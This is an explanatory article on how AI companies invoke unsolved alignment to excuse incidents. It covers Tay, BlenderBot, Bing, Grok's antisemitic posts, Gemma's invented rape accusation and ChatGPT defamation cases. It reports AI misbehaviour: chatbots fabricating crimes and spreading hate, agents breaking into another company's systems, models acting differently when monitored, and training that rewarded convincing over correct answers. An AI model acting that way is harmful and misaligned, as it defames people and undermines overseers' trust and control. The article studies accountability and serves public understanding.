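# Citing unsolved AI alignment to explain or excuse AI incidents

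## What it means to cite an unsolved problem after an AI incident

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the company or person behind it sometimes attributes the failure to a problem nobody has solved, such as chatbots making things up, safety training weakening, or software agents doing things no one asked them to do. They cite the general problem to explain a particular incident, and often to soften the blame for it.

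Google gave an answer of this sort to US senator Marsha Blackburn in November 2025, after its language model Gemma had made up a sexual crime and linked it to her. Google vice-president Karan Bhatia wrote that these "hallucinations" (false statements that a language model presents as fact) were "technical issues common to large-language models", according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). A week earlier, when Blackburn asked about another of Gemma's fabrications at a Senate hearing, a colleague of his had said more bluntly that "it's well known that LLMs will hallucinate". The senator's office published the exchange in *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Lobbying Against Kids Online Safety Act* (2025).

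Both men were right about the technology. Whether that helps Google depends on exactly what remains unsolved and how a fact about all language models bears on one company's decision.

### In what sense alignment is unsolved

Alignment is the general problem of making an AI system reliably do what its makers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Misalignment includes a chatbot making up a crime, and also an agent (a model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps) that ends up accessing someone else's server. Both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use, can contribute to such a failure. A bank is a deployer when it builds a customer-service chatbot on an AI company's model. A developer that runs its own model is also the deployer.

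Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a language model gets its behaviour from examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Developers first feed a neural network billions or trillions of pieces of text and other data. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it, and over weeks or months the network picks up the patterns in the data. Further training then turns this raw model into something like an assistant by rewarding outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic checks, and penalising the rest. Finally, the developer adds filters, web access and a chat window, and releases the product. Training makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, but nobody at any stage writes "never accuse a real person of a crime"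 in a form that the network has to obey.

Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing people that it was correct, without making it correct more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither result required a bug in the code. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave, and that alignment remains "an open scientific problem".

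That was in February 2026, and the year's progress in AI has not closed the question. Researchers who met in Singapore in May were still drawing up a list of priority problems, which became *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is the most sceptical recent account. It examines possible ways to guarantee good behaviour and finds a flaw in each. Deciding whether a simple network has some alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so the work of checking a finished model can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. For more general designs, no procedure can settle every case. Monitoring a model at work misses some problems, and some models behave differently when they detect monitoring. Training optimises a stand-in for what people want, with the results just described.

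These are worst-case findings. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but denies that there is a general guarantee. So "unsolved" has a fairly precise meaning in late 2026: developers can make failures rarer and catch many of those that remain, but they cannot rule them out. A model that fails once in a million conversations and holds ten million a day still fails about ten times a day.

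Großmann also warns that "misalignment" can become a catch-all explanation. A harmful outcome does not show that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system can also do damage by accident or through events outside the model. And if nobody specified the intention in advance, people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. A company that cites misalignment should be able to name the intention its system departed from.

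### The excuse as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can yet prevent this kind of failure.
2. We did what can be done about it.
3. So we deserve less blame for this failure.

Few speakers state the whole argument. Google's witness stated the first premise, added that "we do work at Google very hard to mitigate those hallucinations", and left the senators to draw the conclusion.

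The philosopher J. L. Austin would have called citing an unsolved problem an excuse rather than a justification. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57), he wrote that people who justify an act accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, while people who excuse an act admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any. In his example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. AI companies use both. "Our chatbot helps millions of people, and a few errors are worth it" is a justification, and it needs a different defence from the excuse that "nobody knows how to stop the errors". Austin thought the average excuse gets us only "out of the fire into the frying pan". A developer who pleads that all language models make things up has answered the charge of malice but admitted to supplying a product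 that makes things up.

Austin's more useful lesson is that an excuse should specify exactly which act it is for. He discussed the 1874 trial of Finney, an asylum attendant who turned on the hot tap while a patient was still in the bath and scalded him to death. Finney was found not guilty. "By mistake" describes how he turned on the tap, but not how he scalded the patient, which he never meant to do at all. An AI incident can similarly be divided into the model's production of a false sentence and the company's earlier choice to release the model to the public. "Nobody can prevent it" may well excuse the false sentence, but it doesn't excuse the release, because the company could have withheld the model.

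Alignment is unsolved, but that alone doesn't settle who is to blame for a particular harm, because somebody might have prevented it without solving alignment. A safeguard is any measure that can do this, such as monitoring, access limits or a human check. Bengio and colleagues point out that the danger from a misaligned system depends heavily on where it runs, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent without the password to the payments system is unlikely to empty the account, however badly it was trained. Bengio and colleagues also recommend combining several imperfect layers of defence, as people combine vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection.

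Blackburn made this objection to Google. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), her office reported that Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent a crime when asked the same question, and she inferred that the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology". One answer doesn't prove that, since Gemini might still invent a crime when asked about someone else, but it does suggest that Google knew how to make the failure rarer.

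The use may also have been optional. Developers can release a model to a small group first, release it only through a service they control, or delay the release. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reported that Google took Gemma off its AI Studio website after the complaint but kept it available to developers, so a narrower release was evidently possible.

Some of the people most convinced that alignment is unsolved treat it as a reason for more safeguards and accountability rather than as an excuse. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), who built a multi-agent system that estimates what companies are worth, argue in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, so they want limits on its use and measures against foreseeable harms. Großmann likewise wants those who deploy agents,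 or supply them with resources, to stay identifiable and accountable. If training alone cannot make a model safe, more of the responsibility for safety falls to whoever decides where it runs.

This argument has limits. Blackburn (2025) told Google in her letter to shut Gemma down "until you can control it". If Großmann is right, no general-purpose model will ever meet that condition, and Blackburn's rule would forbid even uses in which an occasional false answer does almost no harm. Safeguards can also fail without anyone having been careless. And sometimes the excuse is good. Suppose that a developer tests a new model on two hundred volunteers who understand the risks, with staff reading every conversation, and the model fails in a way that no one has ever documented. Both premises are then close to the truth, and the developer should receive correspondingly less blame.

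### Five claims in one sentence

In *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, the communication scholar William Benoit (1997) identifies five broad strategies that organisations use when accused of wrongdoing: denial, evading responsibility, making the act seem less offensive, promising to correct it, and asking forgiveness. Citing an unsolved problem falls mostly under evading responsibility, in a form he calls defeasibility. The firm claims that it lacked information about something important, or lacked control over it. Benoit's example is an executive who misses a meeting because nobody told her it had moved, which he says excuses her if it is true.

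Benoit, who studied how reputations are repaired, holds that perceptions matter more than facts for that purpose. But checking whether a statement about AI is true requires separating the claims in it. A single sentence can combine up to five: we could not foresee it, nobody can prevent it, we warned you, the whole industry has it, and the model did it. These claims need different evidence, and some of them contradict each other.

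Companies now find it hard to claim that they could not foresee familiar AI failures. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), an essay on the Blog of the APA, the AI consultant Alexandra Frye points out that the field already knows that chatbots confidently fabricate, that models struggle when conditions differ from their training data, and that nobody can reliably explain a specific output. She borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, the things we know that we do not know, and opaque ignorance, the things we cannot yet imagine. In her view, conscious ignorance brings a duty to test, monitor and respond. She would judge a company more gently for harms that nobody could have imagined, but it would still have to repair the damage, be open about it and compensate people.

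A speaker who calls the failure "a known issue", as Google's witness did, or says "We warned you" can no longer claim to be surprised by it. Both statements can serve as what lawyers call notice, which is proof that a defendant knew or should have known of a danger before the harm. A warning carries some weight against a user who read it and carried on, but none against a bystander, such as a woman falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot she may never have used.

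The fact that the whole industry has a problem is decent evidence that no easy fix exists, since well-funded rivals would presumably have found one. It is much weaker evidence about whether firms took adequate precautions. Every firm may be skipping the same precaution because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, deployers can come under pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

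The remaining explanation is "the model did it". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, called this habit "accountability laundering" at a trade fair in Barcelona. In Benoit's scheme it is closer to shifting the blame, and his example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows why it is unsatisfying. Exxon pointed to the ship's captain, but Exxon had hired him and given him the ship. The same dispute has reached the United Nations, whose scientific panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats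 corporate conduct as a technical mystery that needs computational fixes. They have a point, but it can be taken too far, because a model sometimes does something that no person told it to do, and an investigator who leaves that out has not explained the event.

### Four questions

Whether the excuse holds in a particular case comes down to four questions:

- Was the failure foreseeable? Earlier incidents, published research and the company's own tests all bear on this.
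- Was a safeguard available? It need not have been perfect, only likely enough to help, at a cost that the stakes made reasonable.
- Could the company or person have delayed the use, or narrowed it to fewer people, fewer permissions or less delicate tasks?
- Who bore the risk? Paid testers who know what they are handling differ from customers, and customers differ from strangers who had no say.

All four concern the time before the harm. Großmann notes that negligence law judges conduct by what people could know in advance, and the reason applies outside court as well: once the damage is there, nearly everything looks foreseeable. (Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even after every reasonable precaution, leaves less room for the excuse.)

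The answers do not add up to a score, because an excuse has to meet a higher standard when the stakes are higher. Austin observed that a person can plead that they trod on a snail inadvertently, but not on a baby, even if that was also inadvertent. We expect more care around babies. Similarly, "models make mistakes" might excuse a bad recipe but not a false report of rape, even though the technical cause is the same.

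### Candour and motive

Such a statement can be a useful disclosure rather than a dodge. Users, regulators and other developers need to know what a model gets wrong, and the developer usually knows first. Bengio and colleagues count published limitations and incident reports among the ordinary tools of risk management. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI announced six more incidents and plans for a framework for disclosing misalignment. If the public treats every such disclosure as a confession of fault, companies will make fewer of them. Benoit described the same tension long before chatbots. He advised firms at fault to admit it at once, but conceded that an apology may invite lawsuits.

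Candid and evasive statements can use the same words. "We do not know how to prevent this" might come from an engineer who wants help, a lawyer preparing a defence, or a press office trying to satisfy both. Outsiders rarely see the drafts, and mixed motives are normal, so it is hard to prove what a speaker intended. It is easier to establish what the company knew, what it had already tried and what it could have switched off. Those facts determine whether the excuse is a good one, whatever the reason for offering it.

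## Chatbots that turned abusive: Tay, Bing, BlenderBot and Grok

Between 2016 and 2025, Microsoft (twice), Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain what their newly released chatbots had said. The chatbots' output included racist slurs, stereotypes about Jews, declarations of love to a married journalist and praise for Hitler. The failures are similar enough to make the companies' explanations worth comparing.

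### Tay, BlenderBot and Bing

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours trolls got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic tweets, and Microsoft took it offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) quotes the company's head of research, Peter Lee, who wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

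The end of Lee's apology, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*, reads more like a research programme. Lee wrote that Microsoft could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that developing AI well meant repeated trials with many people, "often in public forums". He also wanted to do this "without offending people in the process", which is hard to reconcile with learning from public mistakes, since some of them will offend people.

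Meta launched BlenderBot 3 as a research demo on 5 August 2022 and warned that it might be offensive. In the announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company acknowledged that "safety remains an open problem". The bot soon made offensive remarks, and Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it appeared to call Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". Three days after the launch, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the announcement. She wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demos were "important for building truly robust conversational AI systems". Meta continued the demo and said it would use the conversations to improve the bot.

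In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, developed with OpenAI, to its search engine Bing. In its launch announcement Microsoft (2023) described its AI systems as "responsible by design" and said it would expand the limited preview to millions of people within weeks. The chatbot soon told one reporter that it had controlled its developers' webcams, and another that he and his wife did not love each other. The roundup *Bing Unbound* collects both conversations.

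Microsoft explained Bing's behaviour in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could give answers that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". It said that long sessions "can confuse the model" about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thanked people who had chatted for two hours but did not apologise, and wrote that making such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

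Lee and Pineau both defended public testing, Lee after apologising and Pineau after expressing pain. The Bing team defended it without doing either, perhaps only because Bing's outbursts were much milder than Tay's. But by 2023 a company could evidently present a misbehaving chatbot as a sign that its testing was working as planned.

### One Grok incident, two explanations

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than a hundred times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which lawmakers of both parties signed. *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025) reported that Grok also described how to break into a Minneapolis scholar's home and sexually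 assault him.

On 12 July xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and attributed the posts to an update in code that feeds the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". The full statement appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update gave Grok a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. These lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

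In August xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave members of Congress the same explanation in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that it was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the model itself had "remained unaffected throughout".

Musk gave his own explanation on the same day as the apology. "It is surprisingly hard to avoid both woke libtard cuck and mechahitler!" he wrote, in a post that Maginative reproduced. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation), "but there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large general model underneath the chatbot, and xAI had just cleared it of blame.

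The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. xAI was explaining why Grok changed overnight, while Musk may have been complaining more broadly that he could not get Grok's politics right at all. According to *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by 80,000 Hours, he had promised that same week to fix an answer that was unflattering to Donald Trump. A model can also be trained on a great deal of vile text and stay polite until somebody instructs it to be rude. The instruction would then explain when the abuse began, but leave open what in the model made it possible.

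There is decent evidence for xAI's part of the explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that only the public Grok had gone wrong, while the version people use in a private tab seemed fine (Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*), as one would expect if the public bot's instructions were at fault. xAI's ablations show that Grok needed those lines to misbehave as it did, but they don't show that the lines would have had the same effect on any model. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that a milder instruction, which xAI had published days earlier, would have done nothing like this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But he wrote before xAI revealed the retired lines, so his doubt doesn't settle the matter. Giving all three lines to rival models and exposing them to the same trolls would be a better test.

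Deleting the lines didn't end the trouble either. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the outburst. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI as saying it had "tweaked the prompts" to fix this.

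The word "bug" also makes the instructions sound more accidental than they were, since somebody had written them. JNS reported that on 6 July, the day before the faulty update, Grok had received an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The update was a mistake, but it pushed Grok further in a direction that xAI had already chosen.

Blame depends only partly on which explanation is right. If a bad update was the cause, review and testing exist to catch such updates. If the training data were the problem, Musk had known about it for weeks. In June he had complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). A company that believes this about its own model has good reason to be careful with instructions that tell the model not to worry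 about giving offence.

Both explanations were also commercially convenient, though that doesn't make either of them false. xAI's explanation protected the reputation of its models in the week of a launch, shortly before the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Musk's explanation also promoted the next foundation model, which he said "should be much better".

### What did the companies learn in public?

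Lee, Pineau and the Bing team all argued roughly that laboratory tests cannot reproduce everything real people will do, so a company has to release a chatbot to make it safe. Meta gave the fullest version of this argument, saying that researchers "can't possibly predict or simulate every conversational scenario" and that the paid annotators who usually chat with research bots don't reflect the diversity of the world. This is true, but a company could say it about any release, so the strength of the argument depends on what the company learned from the particular release.

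Meta learned a fair amount from BlenderBot. It collected 70,000 conversations in a few days, and users who gave feedback flagged 0.11 per cent of replies as inappropriate, 1 per cent as off-topic and 1.36 per cent as nonsensical. These figures are rough, since only a quarter of participants gave feedback and some people enjoy offensive replies too much to flag them. Meta also wanted to train its bot to tell helpful feedback from sabotage, which required examples of sabotage. It promised to share the data with other researchers. Meta did not learn from this that the bot could be offensive, because it had said so beforehand.

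The Bing case is weaker, because one paid tester could have discovered in an afternoon that the chatbot behaves strangely after fifteen questions. Microsoft did learn from real users that people would use a search engine for "social entertainment", which it had not fully expected. It also learned how a remedy would affect them. Microsoft announced limits of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day in a second instalment of *The new Bing & Edge*, and reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 exchanges. Only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft needed real users to collect those statistics, but it could have started with a low cap and raised it as evidence came in, as it planned to do after the embarrassment.

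Microsoft had some grounds for optimism about Tay. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, released in 2014, had millions of users, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, and had not met with similar abuse. The abuse of Tay showed that one public's good behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Motherboard observed that Microsoft seemed to have completely missed that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language, which the company could have learned by reading the site.

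By the time of Grok, it was well known that strangers would goad a chatbot. A CNN report on BlenderBot, carried by the broadcaster KION, had described "a long history of experimental bots quickly running into trouble". Musk nevertheless wrote of "some bumps along the way" to truth-seeking AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Mowshowitz, made the better argument that the failure at least happened on a platform where anyone could search for it and observe it. Polish users did notice the problem before xAI did. That supports letting outsiders inspect a chatbot's output, but xAI could have done so by publishing the transcripts of a small trial.

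### Foresight, safeguards and consent

The excuse gets worse over the decade when judged by the four questions. The first is the easiest to answer, because each company could study its predecessors. Microsoft could learn from Tay when it released Bing, and xAI could learn from Tay, Bing and BlenderBot as well as its own record. In May 2025 Grok expressed scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review, but an update changed the instructions two months later.

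xAI also had a more specific warning. Microsoft had told the world in 2023 that its chatbot sometimes copied the user's tone, with results that nobody intended. One of the lines that xAI blamed in 2025 ordered Grok to do exactly that, on a platform full of people trying to provoke it.

The Irish Times (2025) pointed out that removing hateful material from training data would be very difficult because the data sets are so large, but that some companies check each reply before the user sees it. On the evening of 8 July, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". If it could do this in a day, it could presumably have done it earlier. Such a filter would probably have caught "Adolf Hitler, no question", but it would have missed some of the other posts, because "every damn time", the phrase that Grok attached to Jewish surnames, contains no forbidden word.

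xAI could also have switched Grok off sooner. By its own account it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. It disabled text replies at 3:13 that afternoon, according to 80,000 Hours. Grok therefore kept posting for at least three hours while the company investigated, and stopping it would have required no progress on alignment.

Every company could have started smaller. Meta did the most, by admitting only adults in the United States. Microsoft had a waiting list for Bing, but within two weeks of the launch it had let in more than a million people in 169 countries, as it reported in Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. It shortened the conversations while it enlarged the audience. (It later added a turn counter and a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative", as Microsoft announced.)

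xAI could have tried its update on a small share of Grok's replies. Lim told Congress that "extensive evaluations" precede every update, so either this one bypassed them or they failed to catch it. Nor did the incident delay Grok 4, which xAI launched without a public safety report. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called that "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Those tests would not necessarily reveal whether a chatbot insults Jews.

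The companies differ most in who bore the risk. BlenderBot's users had to confirm that they were over 18 and understood that it might make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to promise not to provoke it deliberately, which is odd because the demo was supposed to show how the bot copes with real people. Users can't accept the risk on behalf of the groups that a bot insults, but BlenderBot's replies at least stayed in a private chat until somebody shared them. People who tried Bing had signed up for a preview, but probably few of them expected a search engine to make personal remarks, such as comments on their marriage.

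Tay and Grok posted in public, so they could target people who weren't users. The Minneapolis scholar had not agreed to take part in any test, and he later reported seeing hundreds of Grok's posts about himself. "Learning in public" is a reasonable defence when the people who might be hurt have agreed to take part. Meta could say this about most of the people BlenderBot affected, but xAI could not say it about the people Grok targeted.

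xAI afterwards deleted the retired instructions, published Grok's system prompt, and told Congress that it had added tests before each release. The lawmakers who wrote to Musk in July had a question about the previous round of promises: which checks had xAI actually introduced after May?

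## False statements about real people: Google, OpenAI and "models hallucinate"

A false statement about a private citizen or a minor celebrity is harder to recognize as a malfunction than Grok's posts about Hitler were, because it looks like ordinary information. ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement, and told a Norwegian father that he had murdered two of his own children. Google's search summaries allegedly said that an author who had once helped the FBI was a murderer serving a life sentence. OpenAI and Google have both correctly noted that language models hallucinate, and one American court has accepted this as part of a successful defence.

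### Why models make things up

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. If its training data contain many consistent statements about a subject, the likely words usually form true statements. If the data contain little or nothing about it, some words are still more likely than others, and the model may produce those instead of "I don't know." In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compares such a model to an actor who gives medical advice on television, convincingly but without expertise.

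The false stories often contain real details. ChatGPT's story about the Norwegian father, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, gave the correct number and sex of his children and named his home town, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). A neighbour who checked those details would have had more reason to believe the rest of the story.

Developers can reduce hallucination, but not eliminate it, by training a model to decline when it is unsure, letting it search the web, or checking its answer against a source. In 2024 the privacy group noyb cited a New York Times report that chatbots made up information between 3 and 27 per cent of the time. Those figures are too old to describe the models of 2026, and no single figure could, because the rate depends on the model, the question and whether the model can look up the answer. A model that searches can also find a real page and misreport it. Google's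 AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, have allegedly made this mistake about real people as recently as September 2026.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT in May 2023 to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, which it said it could not open. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary that identified Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, as the foundation's treasurer and described the lawsuit as accusing him of embezzlement. The real complaint didn't mention Walters. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within an hour and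 a half that the summary was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment, which means that she found nothing in the evidence that needed a trial. She had three grounds:

1. The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it for fact. ChatGPT had warned him, and he knew from experience that it could invent things.
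2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of negligence, and as a public figure he had to prove the much harder "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
3. Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before it allows punitive damages.

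The second ground contains the hallucination defence. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the finding that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT". The judge cited the company's "industry-leading efforts" to align ChatGPT's output with the user's intent and its repeated warnings that the output might be wrong. She thus counted alignment work as evidence of care, although that work had not succeeded in Riehl's case.

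Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all because it knew the model would make things up. The judge answered that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her as saying that under such a standard a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", no matter how careful it was.

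She was right that a publisher can know it will sometimes make mistakes, as newspapers do, without being careless. But a company can be careful about releasing a model in general and still omit a particular precaution. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the document, and then summarised it. A check to prevent this sounds feasible, and an expert might have been able to say whether OpenAI could have built one in 2023. Walters offered no such evidence. He did not show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination.

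The ruling therefore shows that a developer can win by saying "we worked on it and we warned people" when nobody contradicts it. It doesn't show much more, because a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the judge said her first ground was sufficient by itself, so the outcome didn't depend on her view of OpenAI's care. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, nevertheless predicted that the decision would guide future litigation. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2025) welcomed the judge's logic because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. Goldman's blog called the lawsuit "terrible" but observed that a market leader judged by industry standards more or less sets its own.

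### Gemma and the senator

Senator Blackburn's dispute with Google stayed out of court, but it produced evidence about other models, which Walters did not. At the hearing on 29 October 2025, she complained that Gemma had invented a child-rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck and claimed that she had publicly defended him. Google's witness, Markham Erickson, replied that LLMs will hallucinate. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive with an example about herself. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma described a relationship with a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign, which supposedly involved non-consensual acts and prescription drugs. Her campaign took place in 1998, and nobody had ever made such an accusation. Gemma's links to news articles led to error pages and unrelated stories.

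Blackburn repeated her demand for a shutdown and asked Google which tests and filters should have prevented this and why they had failed. Google replied that all language models hallucinate. It added that small open models like Gemma "are not designed to be factual assistants", Axios reported. Google said they were tools for developers to customise, and that trouble arose when consumers used them and entered a misleading premise. This second defence is better, but in making it Google concedes that the harm depends on who gets the model and what they use it for, which Google can influence.

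Castro defended Google, saying that of all the Gemma models, only the smallest version of the newest one gave the false answer. That version has one billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside the network), few enough to run on a phone. It also gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, which is good evidence against Blackburn's charge of political bias but also means that the model would accuse senators of either party of rape.

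Castro's comparison also weakens Google's first defence. All language models hallucinate, but evidently not all of them produce this hallucination. Senator Marsha Blackburn had drawn the same conclusion from Gemini's better answer, and her office quotes her as saying that Google released Gemma "without the safeguards that Google already knows how to implement". That goes too far, because part of the difference is size, and a small model can't hold as much knowledge as a large one. Still, a model needs very little knowledge to decline a question about whether a named person has committed a crime. Google could probably have trained even its smallest model to decline most such questions, though some of the refusals would have annoyed people.

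Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, too late to contain the model. Blackburn pointed out that developers had already built its weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model) into hundreds of applications. This is also a problem for her own demand, because Google can't shut down copies on other people's computers. A company needs to narrow a downloadable model's use before releasing it. Castro replies that developers mostly want small models for jobs like customer service, where political knowledge doesn't matter. This is a fair defence of publishing the weights, but a weaker one of offering the smallest model on a website where a visitor could ask it about a senator.

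### "An area of active research"

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, whether they are harmless or defamatory. In April 2024 noyb, founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong.

OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the man's name, but only by blocking everything about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company's general position was that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, replied that the technology "has to follow the legal requirements, not the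 other way around". She argued that if a system can't produce accurate results, nobody may use it to generate data about individuals.

As De Graaf's reply shows, OpenAI's position overlooks that a company does not have to offer answers about living people while it waits for research that may eventually make models accurate. Taken literally, though, her rule would stop every current chatbot from discussing anybody, including presidents, which is a severe restriction to prevent a few wrong birthdays. The GDPR is a little less strict. It requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so a regulator would still have to decide what was reasonable.

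Holmen's case, which noyb took to Norway's regulator in March 2025, is much more serious. ChatGPT had told him that he was a convicted murderer, had also tried to kill his third son, and was serving 21 years. OpenAI's objection to blocking a name is also weaker here because Holmen is a private citizen rather than a well-known person, and the public would lose almost nothing if ChatGPT could not discuss him.

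OpenAI found a better remedy than a block. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when somebody asked who a person was, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. As the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relates, noyb itself connected the two changes. The company had not solved factual accuracy. It had given the model something to read, which was enough for Holmen's case. (He and noyb still worry that the falsehood remains somewhere inside the model, and noyb argues that the GDPR covers data that a company stores as well as data that it shows.)

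Regulators have been slow to settle the argument. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the birthday complaint was not its alone to decide. Ireland's regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's tracker, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025. In the Holmen case, noyb filed against OpenAI's American company, hoping that Norway's regulator would decide it could investigate.

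### After somebody complains

A developer can most plausibly blame hallucination when nobody has yet told it about the falsehood. OpenAI knew in 2023 that ChatGPT generated false statements, but it had no particular reason to expect any about Walters. Starbuck and the author James Keene say they told Google that its products were generating falsehoods about them, and that the products continued to do so.

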